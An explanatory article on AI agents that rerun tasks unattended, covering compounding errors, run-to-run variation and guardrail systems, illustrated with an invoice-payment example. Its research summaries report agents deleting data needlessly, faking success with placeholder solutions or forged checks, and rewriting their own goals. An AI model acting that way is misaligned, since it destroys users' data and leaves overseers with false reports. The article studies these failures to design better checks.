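# Guardrails, continuous checks and verified context for AI agents that rerun tasks unattended

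## What does it mean for an AI agent to rerun a task written in plain language?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a mailbox or a database, and reads the result before choosing the next action. Several companies now offer agents that repeat a task unattended. A person writes the instruction once in plain language, and the agent carries it out every morning, whenever an email arrives, or repeatedly until some condition holds. This saves work, but nobody is there who might notice an odd result halfway through. Three proposed defences are guardrails, which block forbidden actions; continuous checks, which test the work during and between runs; and verified context, which consists of facts that a person or program has confirmed against a trusted source.

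A hypothetical company receives about forty invoices a week by email. Its accountant gives an agent one instruction: "Every Monday at 8:00, read the past week's invoices, match each one to the supplier list and prepare the payments." The list is stored in the accounting system and contains each supplier's name, bank account and payment terms. For the first month, the accountant compares every prepared payment with its invoice. After that, she approves the whole batch at once because the payments have always been right.

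### Agent, harness and run

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that builds the model's input, calls the tools, keeps the records and decides when to stop. On Monday morning the harness sends the model the accountant's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to open the mailbox. The harness opens it, adds the list of messages to the input and calls the model again. Each cycle of reasoning, action and result is a step, and processing forty invoices can easily take two hundred steps. One execution of the task from start to finish is a run, and the full record of its steps is the trajectory.

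Persistent state is whatever a run leaves behind for the next one. The invoice agent leaves payment drafts, labels on the emails it has processed, and a file of notes, such as which trade name each supplier bills under. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in an essay on such systems that "the memory has to be on disk and not in the context". The context is the text the model receives as input.

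### Schedules, events and conditions

The simplest way to repeat a task is to schedule it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers scheduling in Claude Code, an agent mainly for programming. The user saves a prompt, selects the code repositories and outside services that the agent may use, and picks a frequency, at most once an hour. These tasks run on Anthropic's servers. A second version runs tasks on the user's own computer. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the app starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes, so a task due at 9 in the morning may run at 11 at night. A delay like this can change what the instruction means. If the invoice run slips from Monday to Tuesday and the agent interprets "the past week" as seven days, it skips every invoice that arrived during the 24 hours after the previous run.

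Events can also start a run. Claude Code's cloud tasks respond to activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site, or to a request from another program. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT tasks can respond to Gmail, Slack and GitHub up to 30 times an hour. The invoice agent could then start whenever an email with "invoice" in the subject line arrives, but any stranger could also start it by sending one. When another program sends text with its request to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness labels the text as untrusted data and instructs Claude not to follow any instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows it.

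The remaining method is a loop that repeats until a condition holds. In Claude Code, the user types the command /goal and a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn of work, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent continues, using the evaluator's reason as guidance. Anthropic points out that the evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent's own output shows. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, and OpenAI advises users to name one objective, one stopping condition and the commands that prove progress. The choice of condition matters because an agent can meet one that is easy to check without doing the task correctly. For example, it can satisfy "Every invoice has a prepared payment" by assigning a doubtful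 invoice to the supplier with the closest name.

### What each run inherits

Some products start every run in a new session. Warp's *Scheduled Agents*, a cloud service for coding agents, gives each session a fixed prompt, and nothing carries over unless the user's environment stores it. Snowflake's *Automations* works the same way on the user's computer, and the company advises users to write each prompt as if the agent were seeing the request for the first time. Other products keep the conversation between runs. Claude Code's /loop command repeats a prompt inside one open session, and Anthropic ends the loop after seven days so that a forgotten one cannot run forever. OpenAI's *Automations*, a guide to Codex as it stood in May 2026, describes both options, and the user chooses between them.

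| Feature | What starts a run | What the run receives from earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud task | Schedule, GitHub event, request from a program | Normally no conversation; a new copy of the repository |
| Claude Code local task | Schedule, while the computer is awake | No conversation; the folder as it stands, unfinished edits included, and saved approvals |
| Claude Code /loop | Interval within an open session | The conversation so far |
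| Codex standalone automation | Schedule | No conversation |
| Codex thread automation | Schedule | The thread's context |
| ChatGPT monitoring task | Repeated checks for a change | Information from previous runs |
| Warp scheduled agent | Schedule | Only what the environment stores |

In *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, a tester for Android Authority describes a weekly French lesson that inherited the earlier conversation, so the second instalment concentrated on the exercises he had got wrong in the first. This inheritance is useful in a tutor, and the invoice agent needs it too if the accountant has told it in the chat that two suppliers with similar names are different firms, because a fresh session would lose her correction. But keeping the conversation also preserves any wrong conclusions in it. Even a fresh session doesn't remove every old mistake, because the payment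 drafts, the notes file and the emails already sent are still there the following Monday.

Runs inherit permissions as well as information. By default, Anthropic gives a new cloud task access to all of the user's connected services, including write access, and the agent's actions there appear under the user's name. Google is stricter about how long access lasts. According to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*, the credentials behind a schedule expire every 14 days, so a person must renew them about every second run of a weekly task.

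### Why the same words lead to different actions

A script that prepares payments does the same thing with the same file every time, and a well-written one stops if an invoice lacks a required field. An agent will often carry on and fill a gap in its instructions "with a confident guess", as Osmani puts it. The guess may also change from one run to the next, even with the same file.

Reruns can differ partly by design. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random, favouring the more likely tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial model services return different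 outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds up long series of numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 comes out as 1. The differences inside a model are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem and describes a remedy, a set of operations whose results do not depend on batch size. This makes a run easier to reproduce and investigate, but next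 Monday's run will still differ from this one because the agent will have new invoices and probably a longer notes file.

*MemCode* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for agents, includes a small test of how much results vary between runs. The test repeated the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0 with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, or 13 questions. The first two runs ended with 1,200 and 1,199 correct answers, but they did not get the same questions right. The second did worse on questions about time and slightly better on two other kinds. Some of the variation may come from the automatic marking. Still, a steady average doesn't help the accountant much if a different invoice goes wrong each week.

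Agents that use tools can vary in more ways than systems that answer questions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the sequence of tools an agent calls varies much less than the arguments it passes to them. If that is right, the invoice agent would open the mailbox, search the supplier list and draft a payment in the same order each week, and the variation would be in the supplier number or the amount, where someone glancing at the log is least likely to notice it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs on identical inputs and found that Claude was the most consistent of four models and Llama the least, with the same ranking on question answering and software repair. Disagreement between runs also predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence did. It scored between 0.65 and 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence,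 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of failures from successes. Running a task several times and comparing the results can therefore give an operator some warning of failure, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How "loop engineering" caught on

Programmers were running agents in loops well before the products supported it. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026), a director at Google Cloud, recalls hand-written scripts from earlier in the year, including Geoff Huntley's "Ralph loop", which people tried mostly on personal projects where a mistake would do little harm. The idea reached a wider public in June 2026. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer and the creator of the OpenClaw agent, posted what he called a monthly reminder that people should stop prompting coding agents and instead design loops that prompt them.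 The Indian Express reported the post and remarks to CNBC by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said he no longer writes prompts because Claude writes them. Osmani called the practice "loop engineering" and placed it one level above harness design.

On 17 June, OpenAI announced a relaunch of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which Engadget covered in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*. On 30 June, the Claude Code team published a guide, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), which defines loops as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". The idea also spread beyond programmers. For example, the podcast host Claire Vo suggested that a manager could have an agent review her calendar every Friday and report the cancellations and follow-ups.

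Steinberger and Cherny work for companies that sell model use, and loops consume a lot of it, so their enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. Osmani is more guarded, writing that "a loop running unattended is also a loop making mistakes unattended." By August he was describing how he had almost submitted a batch of agent-written changes without looking at them closely enough. He leaves documentation and test coverage to agents but watches anything that touches security or finance, so by his rule the Monday invoices should not run unattended.

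### Faults, errors and the three defences

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem. In this case, the supplier list contains both Harlow Print and Harlow Printing Supplies, and the instruction does not say what to do when two names are close. An error is the wrong state that results, here a payment draft for Harlow Print with the other firm's bank account. A failure occurs when the task is not done, as when the money goes to the wrong company and Harlow Print remains unpaid. If the accountant spots the mistake in the draft, the error never becomes a failure. If the agent also writes in its notes that the two names belong to one firm, the error becomes a fault for the next run, and small errors can grow this way. A failure is silent if the run ends with a summary that mentions no problem.

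A guardrail is a rule or model outside the agent that allows, blocks or holds a proposed action before it takes effect. The invoice company might have a rule that holds any payment above €10,000 or to an account that is not on the supplier list. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a separate model to allow or block actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval.

Continuous checks test the agent's work during a run, at its end and between runs. After each match, a checker could compare the bank account on the invoice with the one in the draft. Before the next Monday, another could look for invoices paid twice. The checker can be a program, a person or a second language model, called a judge.

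Verified context consists of facts that a person or program has confirmed against a source of record, the system whose entry counts as correct, before the agent receives them. Each fact comes with its origin and date. For example, the agent gets Harlow Print's account number from the accounting system as of that morning, not from a note it wrote three weeks earlier. A fact's provenance is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since.

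## How do small errors add up within a run and across runs?

In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and no step affects the chances of the next. It then gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps and 13% for 200. The invoice run takes about 200 steps, so the agent would make at least one mistake on roughly seven Mondays out of eight.

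Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s. With per-step accuracy p, the number is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore allow much longer runs, which is one reason to have several copies of a model vote on every step. Payments need better than an even chance, though. To get through 200 steps without a mistake on 95% of Mondays, the agent would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.974%, or one wrong step in 3,900.

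Failure can also be modelled over time instead of over steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a person would take. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

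The step formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues describe both assumptions as simplifications, and neither holds in recorded runs of real agents.

### The first mistake and what follows it

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines 2,518 runs: 1,851 tasks in a Linux terminal, 565 repairs to real software projects and 102 analyses of biological data. The agents used Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models in several harnesses. Software runs averaged 28 steps and terminal runs 33, and the longest run had 200.

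A step counted as wrong only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something that changed the state of the task, so opening a file could not be an error. The decision had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that moment. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators separately looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked and standardized the labels that existing datasets gave for every step. For the biology runs, they marked only the first mistake.

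In 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never recovered, meaning the run did not solve its task. In 38.5%, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the error. In 72.6%, the agent kept issuing new actions or declared the task done. All three happened together in 13.7%. When an agent did notice its mistake, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing had visibly failed, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

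These averages combine very different kinds of work. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error trace exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Within each kind of task, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Terminal agents, for example, recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of those where they did not. The invoice run is closer to the terminal tasks, since an accounting system will accept a draft with the wrong supplier's bank account and return no error. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional", partly because the samples are small. Language models scored whether agents noticed their mistakes.

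The second assumption, that one error ruins the run, is wrong in two ways. In 343 runs, the agent solved the task despite a wrong step. In another 588, no step met the annotators' definition of wrong, but the agent failed because several weak decisions added up.

Most failures were also silent. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was labeled "correct" (a figure caption in the same paper gives 83.5%). Failures without a single decisive mistake appear to count as silent automatically, because a run with no wrong steps ends on a correct one. Without those failures, the published totals imply a rate of roughly 70%. A "correct" label on the last step doesn't establish that the agent claimed success, but a person who looked only at the end of the log would have had little reason to investigate.

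Rahman and colleagues also searched for harm, including in runs that had passed, using a keyword scan and a language-model judge. They found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None of these actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. Another deleted the installed packages of its own environment. The researchers also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic test to catch this.

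Irreversible damage was rare in solved runs, occurring in between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150, depending on which of two judges assessed them. But 54% of the unsafe actions occurred in steps that the annotators had accepted as correct, so the step labels would not have revealed them. Deleting a directory, for example, can be accepted as correct because it frees up space for the build. A search for suspicious command patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

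### A two-state model of a run

Every step in the software engineering and terminal runs has a label, so errors can be tracked from one step to the next. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Those four numbers are enough to build a simple model in which the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let a be that chance after a correct step, b the chance after a wrong step, and w the share of steps that are wrong. Over a long run, the agent must switch from correct to wrong steps as often as it switches back, so (1 − w)a = w(1 − b), which gives w = a/(1 + a − b). For software, w is 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%.

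In a 28-step run, the first step has a 95.2% chance of being correct, and each later step has a 97% chance if the one before it was correct. The probability of a run with no errors is therefore 0.952 × 0.97²⁷, or about 42%. If errors were independent at the same overall rate of 4.8%, it would be 0.952²⁸, or about 25%. Runs average about 1.3 wrong steps in both cases, but when errors cluster, more runs have none and the rest have more each.

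The step counts that Rahman and colleagues published for these runs allow a test of the model:

| | Independent errors | Two-state model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: wrong steps | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Software: clean runs | 25% | 42% | 54% |
| Software: wrong steps per flawed run | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Terminal: wrong steps | 11.2% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Terminal: clean runs | 2% | 16% | 55% |
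| Terminal: wrong steps per flawed run | 3.8 | 4.4 | 7.5 |

The two-state model predicts nearly the right total number of errors but too few clean runs, and far too few for terminal tasks. Some of the gap arises because many runs are shorter than average, and short runs are more often clean. Most of the rest is probably due to differences between tasks. An agent handles some tasks without trouble, but on others it fails early and keeps making errors for the remaining steps. The model can't represent both kinds of task because it uses one pair of rates for all runs.

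More than half of runs are clean, but an operator who knew only that 11% of an agent's steps were wrong might expect almost every run to be flawed, and would underestimate how bad the flawed ones are. Many of the errors in a flawed run are consequences of earlier ones. According to the judges in the study, fresh errors made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Action errors, such as invalid commands, were 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes. A team that fixed whatever appeared most often in its logs would therefore mostly be fixing the consequences of earlier mistakes. Finding the first mistake is harder, and even frontier models located it in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs that had one.

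### Why one wrong step leads to another

The model's own transcript is one possible cause. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

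The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Accuracy had also fallen by turn 100 when the whole history was correct, so the length of the text accounts for some of the decline. Larger models were just as susceptible to their own errors. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors. In a related test, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

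This result is encouraging, but it covers only one way an error can spread. In the adding task, a wrong total exists only in the transcript. But an agent that installs the wrong version of a program changes the computer, and every later command that depends on that program may fail even if the model reasons carefully. Two wrong steps in a row can also share a cause, such as a difficult part of the task. The figures from Rahman and colleagues don't separate these explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, a fresh session helps only if the errors come from the transcript.

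In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline to compare actual results against. The departures they found from this baseline suggest that runs tend to go either well or very badly. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model also had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, and these collapses were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers them. The terminal runs fit this pattern better than the software runs, where most agents that made a first mistake still solved the task.

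Most studies compare long tasks with short ones that differ in other ways too. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Performance fell as tasks got longer, but robot agents could break down after only a few consecutive actions, while web agents coped with similar numbers. Planning errors and forgotten constraints became the dominant types of failure. A single p for an agent is therefore misleading, because it depends on the work and on how much the agent has to keep track of. The longer versions also required more coordination, so the decline isn't due to length alone. The researchers checked their automatic classification of failures against human labels on only 40 runs.

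### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

Ord has since revised his view of the constant hazard rate, concluding in February 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). If he is right, the accountant could worry less about the last fifty steps of a run that has gone well so far.

Zhao argues that the usual data cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 1% chance. At the first step, 5.5% of runs fail. By the twenty-first, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, and about 2.2% of the remaining runs fail at that step. The average risk has fallen by more than half, although no individual run has become safer.

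Running the same task twice is one way to test whether an agent's risk of failure per minute stays constant. If it does, the agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a comparable two-hour task once. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If double successes are more common than single successes on tasks twice as long, the risk on each task must be growing faster than its length.

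Zhao applied this reasoning to data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. None of the main analyses showed a declining hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the later release, whether the hazard appeared to rise depended on how METR had obtained the times people take to complete the tasks. Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but so would a disproportionate increase in difficulty for agents on tasks that take people longer. The analysis also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The analysis is a reasonable argument against trusting a run more because it has gone well so far, but much weaker evidence that the risk rises.

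### Repeating a task from a fresh start

If nothing passes from one run to the next, the original formula applies with runs in place of steps. A daily task that succeeds 98% of the time has a 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, chance of getting through 30 days without a failure. A weekly task with the same success rate has a 0.98⁵², or about 35%, chance of getting through a year. Rare harm adds up in the same way. If the rate of irreversible damage in solved runs on coding and science tasks, 3 to 14 cases per 1,150 runs, carried over to a weekly task, that task would have a 13% to 47% chance of at least one case in a year.

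This again assumes independence, now between runs. Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, popularized the measure. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 80%.

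To estimate pass^k from a set of runs, researchers calculate the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four are all successes, so the estimate is 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average when there are few runs.

Real agents seem to lie between the two examples. In METR's data, a model's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. But repeated success is still harder than a single success. Another analysis that Zhao cites, by Merlet Echavarría, found that the tasks agents have an even chance of completing once are about 2.3 times as long as those they have an even chance of completing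 four times in a row.

This partly supports the accountant's decision to check every payment for a month, because a month of checks would reveal a task that always fails. But a month has only four or five runs, and an agent that fails one Monday in five would still have a 41% chance of passing four in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 2% or more at the usual 95% confidence level would take 149 runs without a failure, or nearly three years of Mondays. The benchmarks also repeat an identical task, while the invoice agent receives different invoices every week, so its successes in the first month are probably a weaker guide than one would infer from the 83%.

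### When runs inherit earlier mistakes

Errors add up much faster when a run can leave a false note for later runs to read. Suppose each invoice run has a 2% chance of writing one, for instance that Harlow Print and Harlow Printing Supplies are the same firm, and that every run with this note in its file sends a payment to the wrong account. The chance of a whole year without trouble is still 35%, because the first false note is no likelier than an ordinary failure was before. But if nobody removes the note, the company would expect about twenty bad runs in that year, compared with about one if every run started fresh.

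The two-state formula covers the cases in between. Suppose a is 0.02 and each run with a false note has a one in four chance of being the last before someone corrects it. Then b is 0.75, and a false note survives for four runs on average. About 7% of runs go wrong, or nearly four a year. Under this formula, halving the time that a false note survives reduces the share of runs that go wrong by exactly as much as halving the rate at which the agent writes false notes.

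In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how damage builds up in a document that a model edits repeatedly. They tested 19 models on 52 kinds of professional document, from Python code to sheet music. To avoid writing a correct answer for every edit, they paired each instruction with its reverse. In an accounting example, a model splits a non-profit organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. A model that made no errors would end up with the original ledger. Each edit takes place in a new session, so an error can carry over only through the documents.

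Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. After each round trip, a program written for that kind of document scores how much of the content survives. For example, reordering the ingredients of a recipe doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot. The last column of the table shows the score each model would have ended with if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

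| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Equal damage each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

All five did better than they would have if every round trip did equal damage, again because the damage was clustered. Laban and colleagues found that most round trips left the document almost intact, while a few caused losses of 10 to 30 points or more. Losses of at least 10 points account for about 80% of the total loss. With GPT-5.4, 14% of documents suffered a loss that large in the first round trip. If that risk had been the same for every document in every round trip, 78% would have suffered at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. Some documents seem much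 harder to edit safely than others. Another possible reason is that the edits repeat, and an edit cannot destroy the same detail twice.

Short trials predicted longer-term results poorly. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. Removing irrelevant files improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 after 20, so a notes file that grows every week could cause similar harm. All four models tested with basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average after 20 edits. In longer sequences the damage continued more slowly, and GPT-5.4 had preserved less than 60% of the content after 100 edits.

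Most scheduled tasks would change a document less drastically than 20 complete reorganizations do. The results also depend heavily on the material, since 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Newer models do better too. After 20 edits, GPT-4o from November 2024 kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4 from March 2026 kept 71.5%. For the invoice company, the risk is probably lower in the accounting system, where a payment draft changes a few fields at a time, than in a notes file that the agent rewrites freely. The damage may also be harder to notice with a better model. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly altered it, so a list of suppliers could keep every row and still contain the wrong account numbers.

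## What can guardrails stop, and which errors pass through them?

Suppose Harlow Print sends an invoice for €1,840, and the invoice agent asks the harness to create a payment draft. The request is a structured record with the tool name, supplier number, bank account, amount and invoice number. The harness would pass it straight to the accounting system if there were no guardrail, but with one in place it first sends the request to a separate program. That program looks up whatever its rules require, such as Harlow Print's entry in the supplier list and the payments already prepared that month.

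Besides allowing, blocking or holding a request, the program can return it to the agent with a reason, such as that the account belongs to a different supplier, so the agent can correct it and try again. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a hold for agents that act by writing code. The system scans the finished code for sensitive tools, such as those that change a database, and runs nothing until someone approves.

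Putting the rules in the agent's instructions is simpler but less reliable. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had the policy only in its prompt with one whose tool calls also went through a separately trained guard model. The tests covered ten kinds of policy, using scenarios that were not in the guard's training data. With the guard, attempts to make the agent break the policy succeeded 40% to 44% less often, and the system rejected fewer harmless requests.

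### Rules written in advance

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) presents a small language for writing guardrail rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In the invoice company's rule, the trigger is a request to create a payment draft. The conditions are an amount above €10,000 or an account missing from the supplier list, and the response is to hold the payment. Conditions are short programs, which the user can write or have a language model generate from a description of the agent's tools and the safety requirements. AgentSpec intercepts the function that carries out actions in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, so a rule applies whatever reasoning led to the request. In a test, the rules kept self-driving vehicles from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

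A rule-based guardrail stops only the actions that someone has thought to write a rule against. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline, with three default rules against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. The failures it studied included agents rewriting their own goals and doing extra work that nobody had requested, which none of the three rules covers.

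Most companies already have rules written in policy documents. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, converted such documents into code before the agent started work, and the harness ran the relevant code before each action. They tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench and called the results encouraging but preliminary. Such code always gives the same answer to the same input, and a company can read it before relying on it.

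According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), however, these code guards receive no conversation history, so they can check a ticket's fare class but not whether the agent asked the customer to confirm a change. *PolicyGuard* instead has a language model read the conversation before each call. In *NOMOS* (2026), a reimplementation of this method made simulated runs take 74% longer on average. That is a serious delay for a customer waiting in a chat, but it would probably be acceptable for the invoice run, since nobody is waiting for the drafts at 8:00 on a Monday.

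### Rules with a mathematical proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A permit authorizes a type of action, a requirement adds a condition to it, and a forbid rules an action out. The guardrail combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

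Engineers say a guardrail "fails closed" when it denies an action that it lacks the information to check. For example, if the supplier list is offline, the guardrail cannot confirm the bank account, so it denies the payment.

Rules can refer to earlier events as well as the current state. The invoice company could require the agent to open an invoice before drafting the payment, and forbid a second draft for the same invoice number. LEANGUARD also records each approved action before the tool runs, so if the accounting system doesn't reply, the agent cannot resend the payment while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. The guardrail takes its facts from the database, not from the agent's text, so the agent cannot satisfy a requirement by writing that the accountant has approved the payment.

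The proof shows that the program's decisions always match the logical meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the company's policy or that the database is correct. If someone entered a limit of €100,000 instead of €10,000, LEANGUARD would enforce the wrong limit every time.

Sankar and colleagues tested the system with five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, taken from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They used a language model to draft 45 rules and then corrected them by hand. Without the guardrail, at least 33 forbidden actions took effect, in 28 of the 1,390 attempts. With it, none did, because the same rules define a violation and decide what may run. A more independent check, by a language-model judge that applied the full written policy, found violations in 9.7% of attempts without the guardrail and in 6.5% when the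 guardrail was active and explained its denials. The judge made some mistakes, and other violations concerned parts of the policy that the rules did not cover.

Explaining the denials seemed to help the agents finish their work. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9% when told only that a denied action had not run, and 70.9% when also told which rule they had broken and given a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could be due to chance. It amounts to about 25 tasks, close to the 28 attempts in which the unguarded agents broke a rule. For payments, a few more unfinished tasks are probably acceptable, since the accountant can complete a missing draft more easily than she can recover money from the wrong firm.

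Some of the guardrail's 1,702 denials were false alarms. In 164, the action broke only two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and in 72 it ran into a fault in how the software handled prices. Together these cases make up 14% of the denials.

LEANGUARD can also search for a corrected version of a denied request. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent asks to spend 70, LEANGUARD can propose 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. In a replay of 252 denials caused by wrong values, it found a permitted alternative for 88, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. The researchers ran the search after the tests, so the agents never received the corrections.

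Automatic correction could itself cause errors in the invoice run. Reducing the payment on a €10,400 invoice to the €10,000 limit would satisfy the rule but leave the supplier €400 short. Whoever sets up the guardrail has to specify that it may not change the amount.

### Learned estimates of risk

Some conditions are hard to express in code, such as whether the user actually asked for a change. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that combines code with a language model's judgement. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 converts the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a formula for combining the answers, and code for dates, sums and counts. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records, and a second model, Kev-27B, estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. The gate counts an answer as no only if that probability is 5% or less.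 If the answers don't satisfy the formula, or the code finds a violation, the gate returns the request to the agent with an explanation.

JevAct's gate returns a request at most twice, then lets the agent's next attempt through unchecked so that the agent cannot get stuck. If the checking code crashes, JevAct treats this as no violation. LEANGUARD denies the action in both situations, which is safer for unattended payments.

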